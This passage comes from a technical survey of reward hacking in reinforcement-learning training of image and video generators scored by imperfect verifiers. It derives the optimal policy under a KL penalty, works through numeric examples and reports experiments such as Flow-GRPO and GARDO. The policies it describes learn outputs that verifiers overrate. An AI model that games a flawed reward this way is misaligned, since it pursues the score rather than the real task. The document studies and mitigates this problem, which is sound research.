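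Correct answers and copied hints earned the same reward, yet the copied hints took over. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose the policy has three possible answers, one correct, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected, and training adjusts a separate weight for each. If p_G and p_H are the probabilities of the correct and the wrongly accepted answer, the logarithm of p_H/p_G changes at the rate

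(1 − p_G − p_H)(p_H − p_G)

Training therefore makes whichever accepted answer is already more common even more common. An image generator that usually puts the crown on the wrong side of the sunflower could make that mistake more often if its verifier did not check positions.

Checking a sample of the accepted answers helped greatly. When Moya and colleagues gave the training program true labels for a quarter of them and adjusted the updates to make the known errors less likely, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct after training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using the true verifier at every tenth step mostly eliminated the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it at every second step. For image tasks, the true labels would have to come from people or a much stronger VLM.

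### What regularisers restrain

Most regularisers add no labels. They restrain the reward, the update or the distribution of outputs.

| What it restrains | Examples | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Goal-baseline regularisation for the humanoid, BiMI for game agents | The policy moves freely towards any output that the corrected reward still overrates |
| Update | GRPO's limit on each adjustment, DiffusionNFT's gradual replacement of the old model, Edit-R1's filter for groups with nearly equal scores | Many small changes add up |
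| Distribution of outputs | KL penalty, NP-Edit's distribution matching | Mistakes that are common in the pretrained model remain |

Regularising the reward helps only with the errors it was designed to address. For example, projecting out the background doesn't help if CLIP confuses crossed arms with hanging arms.

Limiting each update mainly prevents sudden damage. If an image's probability can rise by at most 1% per step, it can still become about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried another restraint of this kind while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval's detector reward. They stopped dividing score differences by the group's standard deviation, which had magnified tiny differences. With this change, the trained generator's images scored 6.91 on HPSv3, a model trained on human preferences, compared with 6.73 without the change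 and 9.70 before training.

Constraining the model's output distribution limits how much it can change in total, however many steps training takes. In NP-Edit, removing distribution matching severely reduced image quality. A KL penalty is more common, and its effect has an exact formula.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training tries to maximise

E[r(x)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

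Here r(x) is the verifier's reward for output x, E is the average over the outputs of the policy π, and π₀ is the pretrained model. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the sum of π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over all outputs. We can derive the best policy in four steps.

1. Combine the two terms into one sum: Σ π(x)[r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))].
2. Replace r(x) with β log exp(r(x)/β), which is the same number. The sum becomes −β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))].
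3. Define π\*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective is now β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).
4. The policy can't change β log Z, and a KL divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π\*.

So the best policy is

π\*(x) ∝ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)

*Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) gives the same derivation for diffusion models, with β = 1. The formula describes what training would produce with unlimited time and a policy flexible enough to match π\*.

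Suppose that 60% of a pretrained generator's images are wrong and get a reward of 0 from the verifier, 39% are correct and get 0.8, and the other 1% are wrong but get 1.0. At β = 0.2, the weights of the three groups are 0.60 · e⁰ = 0.60, 0.39 · e⁴ ≈ 21.3 and 0.01 · e⁵ ≈ 1.5. Dividing by their total of 23.4 gives the shares in the table.

| β | Plain failures | Correct | Wrong but loved | Average reward |
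|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 3% | 91% | 6% | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 84% | 16% | 0.83 |
| 0.05 | under 0.01% | 42% | 58% | 0.92 |

As the penalty weakens, the average reward keeps rising, but the share of correct images peaks near β = 0.2 and then falls. The generator with the highest average reward produces incorrect images more than half of the time.

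### Why a realistic image can still be wrong

For any two images a and b, the formula gives the ratio of their probabilities:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose the verifier scores an image full of artifacts 0.2 higher than a correct one, but the pretrained model is a billion times less likely to make it. With a penalty weight of β = 0.05, training multiplies the ratio of bad to correct images by about 55, so the bad image remains extremely rare. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 485 million, and the bad image becomes almost half as common as the correct one. A sufficiently strong penalty therefore protects realism, because a good pretrained model seldom makes unrealistic images.

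A street with a red van is different, because it looks as realistic as a street with a red car. If the pretrained editor makes both equally often, the first factor is 1 and only the verifier's scores can favour one over the other. If the verifier scores them equally, their ratio stays the same whatever β is, so an editor that made the van four times as often as the car would continue to do so. The pretrained model's outputs do partly reflect the instruction, but if it reliably made the right image, it would need little further training.

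Moya and colleagues prove a more general version of this point. If the KL divergence from the pretrained model is K, the share of wrongly accepted outputs can differ from its original value by at most √(K/2). A divergence of 0.02 allows a change of up to 10 percentage points in either direction. They also show that no method relying only on the verifier's verdicts can guarantee fewer errors without also losing correct outputs. If the correct accepted outputs were instead incorrect, and vice versa, the verdicts and the penalty would be the same, so training would proceed identically. An update that reduced errors in one case would therefore reduce correct outputs in the other.

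### Training image generators with and without the penalty

In Flow-GRPO, Liu and colleagues compared training with and without a KL penalty for three rewards. For a flow-matching generator, the KL divergence at each sampling step is the squared difference between the velocities predicted by the trained and original models, multiplied by a factor that depends on the noise. The table shows ratings from DeQA, a separate image-quality model. The original generator scored 4.07.

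| Reward | Task score, no penalty | Task score, penalty | Quality, no penalty | Quality, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval's detector rules | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Accuracy of written text in the image | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore, a model of human preferences | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

Without the penalty, a generator trained with PickScore kept its image quality but settled on one style and made nearly identical images from different starting noise. The penalty prevented this loss of variety. It also let the generator reach nearly the same task scores while keeping its image quality, so it did more than stop training early. Liu and colleagues still saw occasional reward hacking on some prompts.

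None of the three rewards came from a zero-shot VLM. The maze generator in Wan-R1 trained on a VLM's verdicts, with a KL penalty in the standard settings, but still learned to follow wrong paths. That fits the formula, because a video of a ball rolling smoothly down the wrong corridor is still realistic.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a less favourable result for the penalty, which mainly slowed training. When runs with and without it reached comparable rewards, they showed similar reward hacking, such as missing backgrounds and repeated structures.

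The two findings may both be right, because the rewards and training methods differ. The penalty helps at a given reward only if good images can earn that reward. In the worked example, correct images earn 0.8, so any policy with an average reward of 0.92 must produce the overrated images more than half of the time, with or without a penalty. GenEval's rules give full marks to many realistic images, so a generator can score 0.95 without damaging its pictures, and the penalty can favour the realistic ones.

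### The cost of a strong penalty

A strong penalty also limits how much the policy improves where the verifier is right. He et al. trained generators to draw one to nine objects, using GenEval's counting reward, and also tested them on ten.

| Generator | Correct count, 1–9 objects | Correct count, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28% | 1% |
| β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
| β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
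| No penalty | 77% | 28% |

All the trained generators had 2,000 training steps, so some of the gap might close with longer training, as it did in Flow-GRPO. But the formula implies that, at a fixed β, a correct image that the pretrained model almost never makes will stay rare however long training runs, unless its reward is high enough to compensate.

With the penalty, random errors can also reduce accuracy permanently instead of only slowing training. Suppose that 40% of the pretrained model's outputs are right and β is 0.5. With a perfect verifier, π\* is right 83% of the time. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, the average reward gap between right and wrong outputs falls from 1 to 0.7, and π\* is right only 73% of the time, however long training lasts. Gupta and Joshi also conclude that random errors can lower final accuracy when training uses a KL penalty.

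The penalty also involved a trade-off in other image experiments. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that it clearly preserved variety but reduced the gains in prompt following and human preference, and that the result depended strongly on β. *AR-GRPO* (2025) found that the penalty helped balance quality and variety in generators that build an image token by token. In *iADD* (2026), the penalty made training more resistant to hacking, but the paper's own method did better without it.

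He and colleagues tried to reduce this drawback by applying the KL penalty only to suspicious images. Their method, GARDO, compares each image's rank in a batch under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models. It then penalises the roughly 10% of images that the training reward overrates most by comparison. GARDO also replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy from time to time, and gives more weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

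| Training on GenEval's reward | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

GARDO reached the highest GenEval score and avoided most of the drop in HPSv3's rating, though the rating still ended lower than before training. The gain in variety came mostly from the extra weight for unusual images, since variety was 19.98 without it. The two additional reward models supply information that an ordinary KL penalty lacks, but they can flag an error only if they don't share it. One of them rates only how attractive an image looks, so a red van in a beautiful street is unlikely to lower its score.
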